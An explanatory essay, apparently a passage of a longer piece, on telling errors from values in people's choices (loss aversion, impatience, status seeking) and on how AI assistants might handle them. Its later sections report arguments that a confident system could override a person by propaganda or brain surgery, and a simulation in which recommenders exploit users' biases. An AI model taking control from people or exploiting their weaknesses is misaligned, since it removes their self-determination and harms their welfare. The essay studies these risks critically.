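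It is also undecided whether loss aversion is an error. Oprea warns against reading his figures as showing that between 54 and 80 percent of it is error, because gambles may be harder to value than mirrors and so cause more mistakes. Nobody has yet tested loss aversion with the checks that Bernheim and colleagues used on small-stakes risk aversion. About half of Americans in representative surveys weren't loss averse at all, so a system that assumed all its users were loss averse would be wrong about many of them, whether or not loss aversion is an error.

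## Is concern for status a value that should count?

With discounting and risk, researchers could at least catch people contradicting themselves, by reversing a plan or by pricing a certain payment as if it were a gamble. A person who cares about status need never do either. Suppose someone rates every situation with this formula:

score = own income + *w* × (own income − other people's income)

Here *w* is how much a person cares about being ahead or behind. Each situation gets a single number, so even someone with a *w* of 5, who cares about little except what the neighbours earn, can satisfy every choice axiom. The case for or against helping this person get ahead must therefore rest on something other than consistency.

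### How much people care about rank

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 while other people earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases, so the second option would buy twice as much. About half chose the first.

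In thousands of dollars, the formula gives the first option a score of 50 + 25*w* and the second 100 − 100*w*. The first is higher only if *w* is above 0.4, so about half of these people answered as if a one-dollar lead over everyone else were worth more than 40 cents of their own money. They were much less competitive about time off. Only about a fifth preferred having two weeks' holiday when others had one week to having four weeks when others had eight. They cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor.

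These were imaginary choices by people at one university, but later surveys elsewhere found similar patterns. The economist Robin Hanson had complained that *Luxury Fever*, a book on wasteful status-seeking, gave no evidence about which activities cause the most of it. He then reported in *Mea Culpa* that he had found four articles elsewhere. One of them, by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues, used a random sample of Swedes, who cared a good deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure or car safety compared. In Costa Rica, Francisco Alpizar and colleagues found that students cared about rank in cars and houses, but also in holidays and insurance. Studies usually find that people care more about rank in visible goods than in invisible ones, though the line between the two isn't fixed.

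The answers may also overstate how much people want rank for its own sake. Respondents to the Harvard question were told that prices wouldn't change, but some may have doubted this because richer neighbors can push up house prices.

### Neighbours' incomes and happiness

Studies of happiness don't rely on imaginary choices. In 2005, Erzo Luttmer matched Americans' reports of their happiness to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those in richer areas were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. If that is right, a 10 percent raise for everyone in the area would leave people roughly as happy as before. The link was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, which would make sense if they were comparing themselves with those neighbours.

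Luttmer's "neighbours" were everyone in an area of 100,000 people or more, and the result seems to depend on using such a large area. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) compared Americans' well-being with median incomes in their postal district and in the wider metropolitan area. Well-being was lower in richer metropolitan areas but higher in richer postal districts. Richer neighbours can help a person by paying for better parks and schools or by raising hopes of future income, and can hurt by raising the cost of living. A correlation between happiness and neighbours' income therefore reflects all these effects as well as envy.

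An experiment by David Card and colleagues isolates the effect of comparison better. They told a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about a website that listed every colleague's salary. Employees who earned less than the median for their kind of job in their department became less satisfied and more likely to look for other work, while those who earned more than the median became no happier. If the same holds in other workplaces, an assistant that told everyone in an office what everyone else earned might lower total happiness there, though some underpaid people could use the information.

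There is good evidence that many people care about their relative position. The evidence on how much they care is weaker. None of this evidence shows whether they would stop caring if low rank had no other disadvantages.

### How everyone can lose without anyone making a mistake

Ruth and Carl are neighbors, and each is choosing a car. Someone who buys an ordinary car has plenty of money left for retirement and a life worth 10 units. Someone who buys an expensive one has less money left and a life worth 7. But having the better car of the two adds 5 units, and having the worse one subtracts 5. In each cell, Ruth's total comes first.

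| | Carl buys the ordinary car | Carl buys the expensive car |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth buys the ordinary car** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Ruth buys the expensive car** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

Ruth does better with the expensive car whichever car Carl buys, by 12 to 10 if he buys the ordinary one and by 7 to 5 if he buys the expensive one. The same is true for Carl, so both buy expensive cars and end up with 7 each. If both had bought ordinary cars, they would still have been level with each other, but with 10 each.

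Ruth and Carl each made the best available choice given what the other did, so neither made an error under the definition in the first section. Better assistants wouldn't help. If each had an assistant that understood them perfectly and served only them, both assistants would recommend the expensive car.

The economist Robert Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, defines a *positional good* as one whose value to its owner depends strongly on how it compares with other people's. For example, a good suit for a job interview is one that looks better than the other candidates' suits, so when some candidates wear expensive ones, they make everyone else's look worse.

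Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, adds that the waste arises because people care about rank more in some things than in others. If Carl could see Ruth's retirement account as easily as her car, and she cared as much about beating him in savings, she would lose as much rank by saving less as she gained by buying a better car. She would then have no reason to shift money towards cars. But Carl can't see her retirement account. According to Commonweal, Frank's book *Falling Behind* uses this idea to explain why Americans spend so much to so little purpose. Spending that is rational for each person can be self-defeating when everybody does it.

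People who say they save too little may have present bias, or they may simply enjoy spending. They may also be in Ruth's position, wishing that everyone would save more but unwilling to go first. A lock on savings would help a person with present bias, but it would hurt Ruth if only she had one, because Carl would still buy the expensive car and she would get 5 instead of 7.

### When the wish for rank is a mistake, or a wish for something else

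Some people do make mistakes about status, and a typical mistake is mispredicting how much it will matter. Kőszegi and Rabin consider people who move to a richer neighbourhood, where they rank lower, and are less happy there. These people may have wrongly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours, in which case an assistant could have helped by telling them how earlier movers felt a year later. Or they may have known they would feel envious and moved anyway, because letting envy run their lives would have bothered them even more.

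The two kinds of mover make the same choice and report the same drop in happiness. An assistant could tell them apart by asking, before the move, whom they expect to compare themselves with and how they expect to feel. It matters which kind of mover the user is. An assistant that steered the second kind towards a cheaper street, where they would rank higher, would raise their mood by giving in to a feeling they had decided not to obey. (The findings on postal districts also suggest that moving to a richer street may not make people less happy in the first place.)

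People can also seek rank as a means to something else. A job candidate who wants an expensive suit to get the job would happily wear a cheap one if everyone else did. Parents may strain their budget to buy a house on an expensive street because the better school is there. Rank isn't a value for these people, since they don't want it for its own sake, but pursuing it isn't an error either.

Respect is different because a person can often get it without taking it from anyone. If Ruth wants the car because she thinks it will make the neighbours respect her, an assistant might point out that they seem to admire the woman who runs the football club and drives a van. Carl could be respected for something else. But if Ruth wants to be respected *more than Carl*, the table describes their situation again. Most of the evidence that people everywhere seek status is about respect rather than being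 ahead of others.

A value learner could look for the difference by varying what other people see. If someone would still pay for an expensive car that the neighbours never saw, they probably like the car. Someone who would secretly pay to make a neighbour's car worse wants rank itself, or at least wants the neighbour to have less. In a 2001 experiment by Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald, most participants gave up some of their own winnings to destroy other people's. Envy wasn't the only motive, because many of them also seemed to care whether the others had deserved the money.

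### Leaving some preferences out of the count

If Ruth does want to be ahead for its own sake, has correctly predicted how it will feel, and still wants it after reflection, any remaining objection to her wish is a moral one.

Suppose too that Ruth cares about status twice as much as Carl, so that having the better car adds 10 to her reward and having the worse one subtracts 10. If only Ruth buys the expensive car, she gets 17 and Carl gets 5, for a total of 22, compared with 20 if neither buys one. A value learner that serves the whole street by adding up everyone's rewards would therefore get Ruth the expensive car and talk Carl out of buying one, leaving him worse off because she cares more. Users would also soon notice that they could get more by caring more about status, or by saying they do.

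*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprints an essay by the economist John Harsanyi that would avoid this result. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought the final test of what is good for someone is what that person would prefer with full information and careful reasoning. But he would leave some preferences, including "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", out of the social total even if they passed that test. He argued that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of ill will. He still counted people with such feelings as members of the moral community, but excluded the part of them that has those feelings.

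The philosopher Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion *laundering* preferences. Goodin (1995), *Laundering preferences*, points out that simply adding up preferences doesn't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. The usual response is to give potential victims rights that no total can override. Goodin thinks we should try to clean up the preferences that go into the total before retreating to rights.

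A large part of the case for excluding concern for status is that many people's small losses can add up to outweigh one person's large loss. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example from Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority dislikes the mere presence of a small minority. If the majority is big enough, its discomfort will outweigh anything the minority could lose. Envy adds up in the same way. If 1,500 people each lose a hundredth of a unit when a newcomer does well, they lose 15 units in total, which is more than everything Ruth has when she and Carl both buy ordinary cars. Chang concludes that a system should exclude such preferences completely, because if it only gave them less weight, a larger crowd would bring the problem back.

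A value learner that followed Harsanyi would still learn that Ruth wants to be ahead, and would need to know this to predict what she will do. But it would give that wish zero weight when deciding for the street. Without the points for rank, the total is 17 with Ruth's expensive car and 20 with two ordinary cars, so the system would favour the ordinary cars.

In the original table, both people care equally about rank, so one person's gain in rank cancels the other's loss. Whether or not the system counts rank, the totals are 20 with no expensive cars, 17 with one and 14 with two. Laundering changes the verdict only when people care about rank to different degrees, or when losing rank hurts them more than gaining it pleases them, as it seemed to at the University of California.

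### Whose values does the filter contain?

Sen and Williams object that nothing in the idea of a preference singles out the ones Harsanyi rejects. He presumably doesn't mean to exclude every preference that one person can satisfy only by disappointing another, since that would rule out wanting to win a chess match or get a job. If he means to exclude preferences that are *against* other people's preferences, his own objection to envy would be excluded too. Sen and Williams conclude that the exclusion rests on a moral judgement, and they warn that the same reasoning could remove every preference that comes from a non-utilitarian outlook. Harsanyi partly conceded the point in a note, where he wrote that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he left it for another occasion.

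The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to decide which preferences should count without judging whether they are nasty. He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what one has oneself, from *external* preferences, about what other people have, and proposed counting only the personal ones. He argued that counting external preferences makes a person's share depend on how much others like them. According to Chang, H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Dworkin's rule also excludes too much, because a mother's wish that her daughter do well and a stranger's wish that nobody go hungry are both external preferences.

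Status concern also falls on both sides of Dworkin's line, because Ruth's wish to be ahead of Carl is about both what she has and what he has. Chang suggests counting even moral and political attitudes where they shape how people want to live their own lives, and ignoring them where they concern how others should live. A system that followed this approach would respect Ruth's wish for a splendid car and ignore her wish that Carl not have one. This seems about right morally, but it wouldn't stop the contest, because Ruth and Carl could still buy expensive cars for their own reasons.

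*Consistency between taste* discusses a different test for laundering, which is to imagine that everyone had the taste in question. Everyone on a street can have a warm house, but they can't all have the best car, so the wish for the best car fails a simple version of this test. The wish to win the chess match fails too, but nobody wants to launder that, presumably because the loser agreed to play and may have enjoyed the game, whereas Carl never entered a competition with Ruth.

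All of these proposals are open to the charge that the designer has replaced people's values with the designer's own. Goodin's best reply, which Chang develops, is that the designer already brought in one value, that everyone matters equally, by deciding to add up everyone's preferences. A preference that someone should have less is hostile to that value, so refusing to count it only applies the value consistently. This is a good reason to exclude contempt for a minority, but a less convincing reason to exclude Ruth's preference, because she may think Carl matters just as much as she does and still want the better car.

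Laundering can also block deals that everyone wants. Suppose Ruth, who cares twice as much, offers Carl money worth 6 units if he lets her have the only expensive car. She ends up with 17 − 6 = 11 and he ends up with 5 + 6 = 11, so both do better than the 10 they would get from two ordinary cars. A system that ignores rank would block this deal because, without rank, the street's total falls from 20 to 17. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any measure of welfare that counts anything besides how well off people are in their own view will sometimes favor making everyone worse off. Chang would let unanimous agreement come first and launder preferences only where people's interests conflict. A value learner could follow that rule quite easily, but it should make sure that Carl really agrees, because some people would find it humiliating to accept money for being outranked.

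### Taxing the contest instead

Frank would leave Ruth's preference as it is and raise the price of acting on it. In the table, buying an expensive car lowers the other neighbour's rank by 5 units, which the buyer ignores. If a government taxed the car at 6 units, neither Ruth nor Carl would buy it when they care equally about rank. Ruth would get 12 − 6 = 6 by buying alone, less than the 10 each gets, untaxed, when both keep their ordinary cars. If Ruth cared twice as much, she would still buy the car and end up with 17 − 6 = 11. Carl wouldn't buy one, and if the government gave him the 6 units, he would also have 11. The tax produces the same result as the private deal, without anyone having to judge whether Ruth's wish is respectable.

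Frank proposes a steeply progressive consumption tax. Households would pay tax on what they spend rather than what they earn, at rates that rise with their spending. This would make saving more attractive and competing for status more expensive.

The objection that this lets Carl's envy restrict Ruth's freedom has two answers. John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and hurt feelings are a doubtful kind of harm. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank answers that restricting many of these contests passes Mill's test because they impose large economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them. The candidate in the cheaper suit, for example, may lose the job as well as some pride. The second answer is that even if a designer agrees with Harsanyi and gives envy no weight, two expensive cars still leave Ruth and Carl with 14 units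 instead of 20. The wasted money is a reason to discourage the contest, regardless of anyone's feelings about rank.

McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank’s Progressive Consumption Tax*, object that the tax overlooks how capitalism turns luxuries into necessities. The rich people who bought the first mobile phones may have been showing off, but they also helped pay to develop the phones everyone has now. The table leaves out such benefits. It also makes the two neighbours equally rich, so both gain from ending the contest. *Cardinal Sins?* examines a model with unequal incomes and finds that the spending levels that are best for society as a whole can leave the rich worse off than the contest did. This may be fair, like making a factory owner pay for pollution downstream, but it isn't the gain for everyone that the table suggests.

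Hanson asks in *Against Makeup?* whether supporters of such taxes would apply them wherever people waste effort on status, or only where they already disapproved of the spending. Attractiveness was among the most competitive items in the Harvard survey, so a consistent policy would at least have to consider taxing cosmetics. The question applies equally to the designer of a value learner, who could easily discourage sports cars but overlook the effort that people like the designer put into getting their children into famous universities.

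A company that runs assistants can't tax anyone, but it can do some of what Frank wants when it serves both neighbours. Frank notes that people often find it impractical to negotiate their way out of these contests, and assistants could make negotiating easy. They could offer Ruth and Carl an agreement that each will buy the ordinary car if the other does. When both care equally about rank, both would accept, and each would get 10 instead of 7. The system would have to count their concern for status to see why they need the agreement, but it wouldn't have to help either outrank the other. If Carl used a different company's assistant, or none, Ruth's assistant couldn't offer this agreement, and its best advice for her own sake would still be to buy the expensive car.

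## What should a system do while the question is unsettled?

An assistant has to do something on payday even if nobody knows whether its user's impatience is an error. If the impatience is present bias and the assistant treats it as a value, it helps the user spend spare money that the user would probably have spent anyway. But if the user really does value spending sooner, an assistant that treats this as an error can leave the user worse off than having no assistant.

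Users are likely to notice when an assistant wrongly overrides a tendency, but not when it wrongly indulges one. Someone whose assistant blocks a purchase they really wanted will complain or switch it off, while someone whose assistant indulges a weakness may think the service is excellent. A company that judges its assistant by complaints will therefore tend to correct too little, even where indulgence does more harm. Because nearly everyone shares these tendencies, a company that misjudges one will make the same mistake with nearly every user.

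### When to comply, correct or ask

Take the person who can have 100 today or 110 tomorrow, and would take the 100. On Reading A this is present bias, and an assistant that takes the 100 costs its user 8.9. On Reading B the person really enjoys getting money on the spot, and an assistant that waits costs them 16.1. If *q* is the probability that Reading A is right, then

expected loss from complying = 8.9 × *q*

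expected loss from correcting = 16.1 × (1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* is 16.1 / 25, or 0.644. So an assistant that can't ask should wait for the 110 only if it is more than 64 percent sure that the tendency is an error. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 36 percent.

Suppose that asking costs the user 2 units of bother. If people always answered correctly, asking would be best whenever *q* was between 22 and 88 percent. But suppose they are right about themselves only 80 percent of the time, whichever reading is true. The assistant then acts on a wrong answer one time in five, so

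expected loss from asking = 2 + 0.2 × (8.9 × *q* + 16.1 × (1 − *q*))

| Probability that it is an error | Loss from complying | Loss from correcting | Loss from asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 12.9 | 4.9 | Comply |
| 60% | 5.3 | 6.4 | 4.4 | Ask |
| 90% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | Correct |

Asking is now best only when *q* is between about 50 and 74 percent. A question that people would answer the same way on either reading is never worth asking. The same goes for experiments on users. The forced failures that Biechy and colleagues used to detect confirmation bias, for example, would only annoy a user whose bias they can't detect.

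The hard part is estimating *q*, because watching people make more choices between payments on different dates can't change the estimate. The designer has to use other evidence, such as whether people keep the tendency once they understand their options, and reasonable designers will disagree. A designer who puts *q* at 50 percent and one who puts it at 90 percent would build assistants that do opposite things for the same user.

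### Would a confident system take over?

A system that sometimes disobeys can serve its user better than one that never does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a robot that takes orders from a person, infers from them what the person wants, and may then do something else. If the robot's model of the person is correct, always obeying is the best policy only when the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying.

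Armstrong and Mindermann extend this argument to a hypothetical system that can override a person, by means ranging from propaganda to brain surgery, so that the person then pursues whatever the system chooses. If the person is at all irrational, they will achieve less of what they want when left alone than they could. The system could achieve more of it by making them pursue their own aims perfectly, so a system that served them as well as it could would take control away from them.

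Being perfectly rational might not protect the person either. Suppose the system scores outcomes from 0 to 100, and the world is so difficult that this person can achieve only 10. The system could make the person want something very easy, but doing so would lose 1 of those 10 points. It assigns a 5 percent probability to the new goal being what the person truly wants, in which case the score is 100. Otherwise, the score is 9. The expected score from overriding the person is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, which is higher than the 10 from leaving them alone.

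The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no weight to the person's loss of control. Armstrong and Mindermann admit in a footnote that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A designer could add a penalty for losing control. If the person choosing between the 100 and the 110 loses 3 units whenever the assistant overrules them, even when it is right about the money, the assistant should wait for the 110 only if it is 76 percent sure of an error, rather than 64. A large enough benefit would still outweigh any such penalty, so a designer who thinks that brain surgery is wrong however much it improves someone's saving needs a rule against it.

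The argument also depends on the system's confidence in its model of the person, which Milli and colleagues give reasons to distrust. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Including irrelevant things in the model made the robot obey more often than it needed to, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. They also suggest that a robot using the best-fitting estimate of what a person wants should obey nearly all first orders, so if it refuses many of them, its model is probably missing something. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

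The simulated people in this work made only random mistakes, so the robot could learn what they wanted by watching them, and it obeyed less as it learned more. When people share a tendency, a system can't justify becoming less obedient in this way. If it becomes more confident in Reading A just by watching choices between 100 and 110, that added confidence must come from its designer's assumptions.

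This is a good practical reason to use several models of human error. An assistant whose only model is present bias has a *q* of 1 and will always wait for the 110. An assistant that also allows for Reading B will often have reason to ask. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest choosing models in which people make resource-rational use of their limited time. A system built this way would give more weight to choices that people had thought about for longer. This approach would help exclude absurd models, such as a planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants. It would help less with the choice between the 100 and the 110, because a person can think about it for an hour and still want the 100.

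### Is it dangerous for a system to know people's biases?

To correct an error, a system needs to know about it, but it could also use that knowledge to exploit people. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. To achieve its goals, a system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they like, while one that knows only their irrationalities has to exploit them.

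They illustrate this with a simulated website that recommends one video a day from 1,000 new ones. Each video has five features that appeal to people's tastes, such as its genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Write *d* for how far a video is from the user's tastes, and *t* for how far its tricks are from the ones that work on this user. The chance that the user watches to the end is

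exp(−*d*² − *t*²)

and the benefit to the user, compared with doing something else, is

10 − 100 × *d*²

Suppose one video suits a user's tastes perfectly but uses the wrong tricks, with *d*² = 0 and *t*² = 0.6. The user has a 55 percent chance of finishing it and would gain 10. Another video suits the user's tastes slightly less well but uses tricks closer to the right ones, with *d*² = 0.12 and *t*² = 0.1. The user has an 80 percent chance of finishing that one but would lose 2. A system that chooses the video the user is most likely to finish will recommend the second.

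Gorman and Armstrong ran five systems on 150 simulated users. Four tried to get users to finish videos, and all four left users worse off than if they had done something else. Of these, the one that started out knowing only people's tastes did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned which tricks worked. The one that knew both tastes and tricks from the start got users to finish about 77 percent of videos and left them an average of 2.4 points worse off. The fifth system always chose the video closest to the user's tastes. Users finished only about 46 percent of these videos but gained about 3 points.

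The simulation shows that knowledge of biases is dangerous in a system that works against its users. It doesn't show the same for a system that works for them, because the only such system in the simulation picked the best video and had no use for information about tricks. A savings assistant might use knowledge of biases to warn a user about a sale timed for payday, for instance, and Chan and colleagues found that knowing someone's bias can make it easier to infer what they want. The size of the danger also depends on how much users value the tricks themselves. Some viewers love cliffhangers, but Gorman and Armstrong assumed that tricks had no value to the user, so matching tricks to users could never benefit them.

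One proposal is to teach systems people's values directly, instead of teaching them biases and having them deduce values from behaviour. This is sensible where people agree on which tendencies are values and which are errors, but they disagree about impatience and concern for status. It is more useful to limit who holds information about a user's tendencies. A profile of when a user is most likely to give in to temptation would be worth a lot to a shop, so a company that runs both an assistant and a marketplace should prevent the marketplace from accessing the assistant's profiles.

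### Should an assistant go by what people say or what they choose?

An assistant can ask its user whether the impatience is a weakness or a preference, but people aren't always good at explaining what they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people often mentioned quality and personalisation when discussing help with emails, although neither predicted which emails they wanted help with. The researchers suspect that people gave reasons that sounded respectable. Someone who tells an assistant "I really ought to save more" may be doing the same.

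*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people guide an AI agent better by describing what they want or by letting it see their choices. The study asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between lotteries, then to write instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's choices, and another received only the instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves, and each agent tried to predict them. Real money depended on both the participants' decisions and the agents' decisions.

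The agent that saw the choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones correctly, compared with 71 percent for the agent that read the instructions. An agent with no information about the person was right 65 percent of the time, so neither kind of guidance added much. Just two well-chosen examples were as useful as the written instructions. The problem seems to have been how people wrote the instructions, because an agent scored 73 percent when it followed instructions that the model wrote from a person's 13 choices.

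The agent that saw people's choices had a bigger advantage over the agent that read their instructions when people often broke expected utility theory in the ways that Allais made famous. Each extra violation was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent that read instructions, but only 2.6 points for the agent that saw choices. When the two agents differed in accuracy and people had to pick one, 56 percent picked the more accurate agent, which is not reliably different from guessing.

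This is useful evidence about how to tell an agent what one usually does, but it doesn't show whether that behavior is a mistake, because Ellis and Huang scored the agents against people's own later choices. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payment", then gives in to caution in four of the new lotteries. The agent that followed the instruction would lose marks for all four, even if the person would prefer the agent's choices to their own. The researchers note that where people have present bias, it may be unclear which preferences are the true ones.

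Developers can't avoid taking sides, because what people say and what they choose will sometimes conflict. When the two agents disagreed, Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both kinds of information. Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of its disagreements, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent of its own disagreements. Two users with the same habits and stated plans could therefore be treated differently depending on which company's model they use.

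### Do people want a rational chooser to decide for them?

In the Bonn experiment on choice axioms, students who asked for an axiom could also let it determine a real choice between lotteries they hadn't yet seen. Herweg and colleagues found that students delegated the choice in 61 percent of cases.

Most students who broke an axiom by mistake did want this help. In 97 percent of the violations that the researchers classed as mistakes, the student had asked for the axiom from the start. (This figure is high partly because a violation counted as a mistake only if the student wanted the axiom at the end, and students rarely changed their minds.) Among the violations classed as intentional, 29 percent came from students who had first asked for the axiom and then dropped it after seeing what it would have chosen. People can therefore agree to a rule in the abstract and object to the choices it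 produces, so an assistant should show its user some concrete results before relying on a general permission.

A little under half of the students behaved consistently enough to classify. About a quarter of these never broke an axiom, another quarter broke axioms only by mistake, and the rest broke at least one on purpose. A single setting labelled "make my choices rational" would suit the second group but not the third. Asking about each axiom separately would be better, since the students wanted to follow some axioms much more than others.

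The way an assistant asks for permission probably matters too. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 students lotteries in the same layout as the Ohio experiment. These students asked for the axioms 64 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent in Ohio. The absurd rules in the Ohio experiment may explain part of the gap, but the wording may too, since the Ohio researchers called the axioms "rules" and the Bonn researchers didn't.

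### Help that users can undo

An assistant may be able to avoid asking by making its corrections easy to reverse. Suppose it waits for the 110 by default but shows a button that takes the 100 after all, and pressing the button costs 1 unit of bother. On Reading B, the user always presses it and loses only 1. On Reading A, suppose the user gives in half the time, losing 9.9 each time, or 4.95 on average. The expected loss is then

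4.95 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)

With these figures, the button is better than complying, correcting or asking whenever *q* is between 20 and 75 percent. It works because the people who would lose most from the correction are the ones most likely to undo it. But if everyone with present bias pressed the button, they would be slightly worse off than with an assistant that complied. Making the button slower to use would help them resist, but it would also spoil the pleasure of immediate money for anyone who really values it.

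An optional commitment avoids part of this problem because the user chooses it in advance. The assistant might offer to move $500 into savings before payday, let the user decline, and ask again after a few months. Some people accept such offers and most don't, as the savings accounts in the Philippines showed. Offering commitments is a form of libertarian paternalism, and the designer still has to decide which ones to offer and how often. An assistant that offers to lock up savings every week but never offers to set money aside for a holiday favors saving over spending.

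Some help is also less reversible than it looks. Holding money back when in doubt seems the better choice, because money in a savings account can still be spent next month, while money spent on a jacket is mostly gone. But if the money was for a party on Saturday, releasing it on Sunday doesn't undo the harm.

### Following norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. It shouldn't try to maximise its user's preferences, which may be incomplete and change over time. Similarly, a financial adviser knows she mustn't move a client's money without permission, even if she has no theory of what the client most deeply wants.

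On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values, or that what the person wants in one setting carries over to another. When options are good in such different ways that none is better overall, the assistant should help the person make an informed choice without trying to optimise their life. It should allow the person's values to change but not manipulate them, and it may refuse to help the person harm others.

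Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do some of this without describing it that way. When human raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is truthful or harmless, they apply a standard rather than report what they would like for themselves. Researchers still write mostly about preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 prominent papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

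Norms have an advantage for the disputed tendencies, because people who disagree about whether impatience is an error might still agree on how an assistant should behave. They might accept, for example, that it should make a purchase its user asks for, mention once that the purchase conflicts with the user's own savings plan, and never time a suggestion for moments when the user's self-control is weak. An auditor could check most of this from the assistant's records without knowing whether anyone's impatience was an error.

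But norms don't remove the need to sort errors from values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. When the user asks for the 100 today, the assistant still has to decide whether the request conflicts with the user's values or expresses them. The people who write the norms will also have these tendencies, so they could negotiate in good faith and still agree on norms that neglect old age.

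### What if there is no fact to find?

The expected-loss example assumes that either Reading A or Reading B is true and the assistant doesn't know which. On another view, neither need be true, because people often have no settled preference until they are asked or have to choose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, among others, which suggests that people often construct their preferences on the spot. People may rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer affects what they come to prefer.

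If that is right, an assistant that asks about the jacket at the checkout and again on Sunday evening is helping to produce two preferences, rather than measuring one preference twice with some error. Neither preference would be a distorted version of the other, so it would make no sense to ask for the probability that the user's impatience is an error.

This view is convincing for some choices. It fits the people who valued a mug at $7.12 if they already owned it and $3.12 if they didn't, and perhaps the person who would wait for 110 when choosing a month ahead but not on the day. It is much less convincing as an account of everything people want. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less and dreads losing their home, however the question is worded. People may construct a preference each time they choose, yet arrive at much the same one because they have the same reasons.

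If the view were right, a value learner could still correct false beliefs. Someone who thinks a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads is wrong, whatever they prefer. The system would also have to watch its own influence. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as the problem of governing how people's preferences change as they use a system. They want those changes to be coherent, based on good evidence, acceptable to the person on reflection and protected from manipulation, and to leave the person more able to act. For a savings assistant, this might mean asking about a purchase in different ways and at different times, and never choosing a wording because it elicits preferences that are easy to satisfy.

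These standards bring back part of the problem, because someone has to say which influences count as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones. The override argument also becomes more worrying if there was no fact about what a user wanted, because a system that makes them want something easy can't then be wrong about what they wanted before. A designer who thinks there was no such fact therefore needs firmer limits on influence than one who thinks people have hidden preferences to protect.

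If the user's answers keep changing, the assistant can show them the conflicting answers side by side and ask them to choose a rule for their own money. They can change the rule later. On the no-fact view, the user would be deciding how much next year should matter to them rather than reporting something they already knew.
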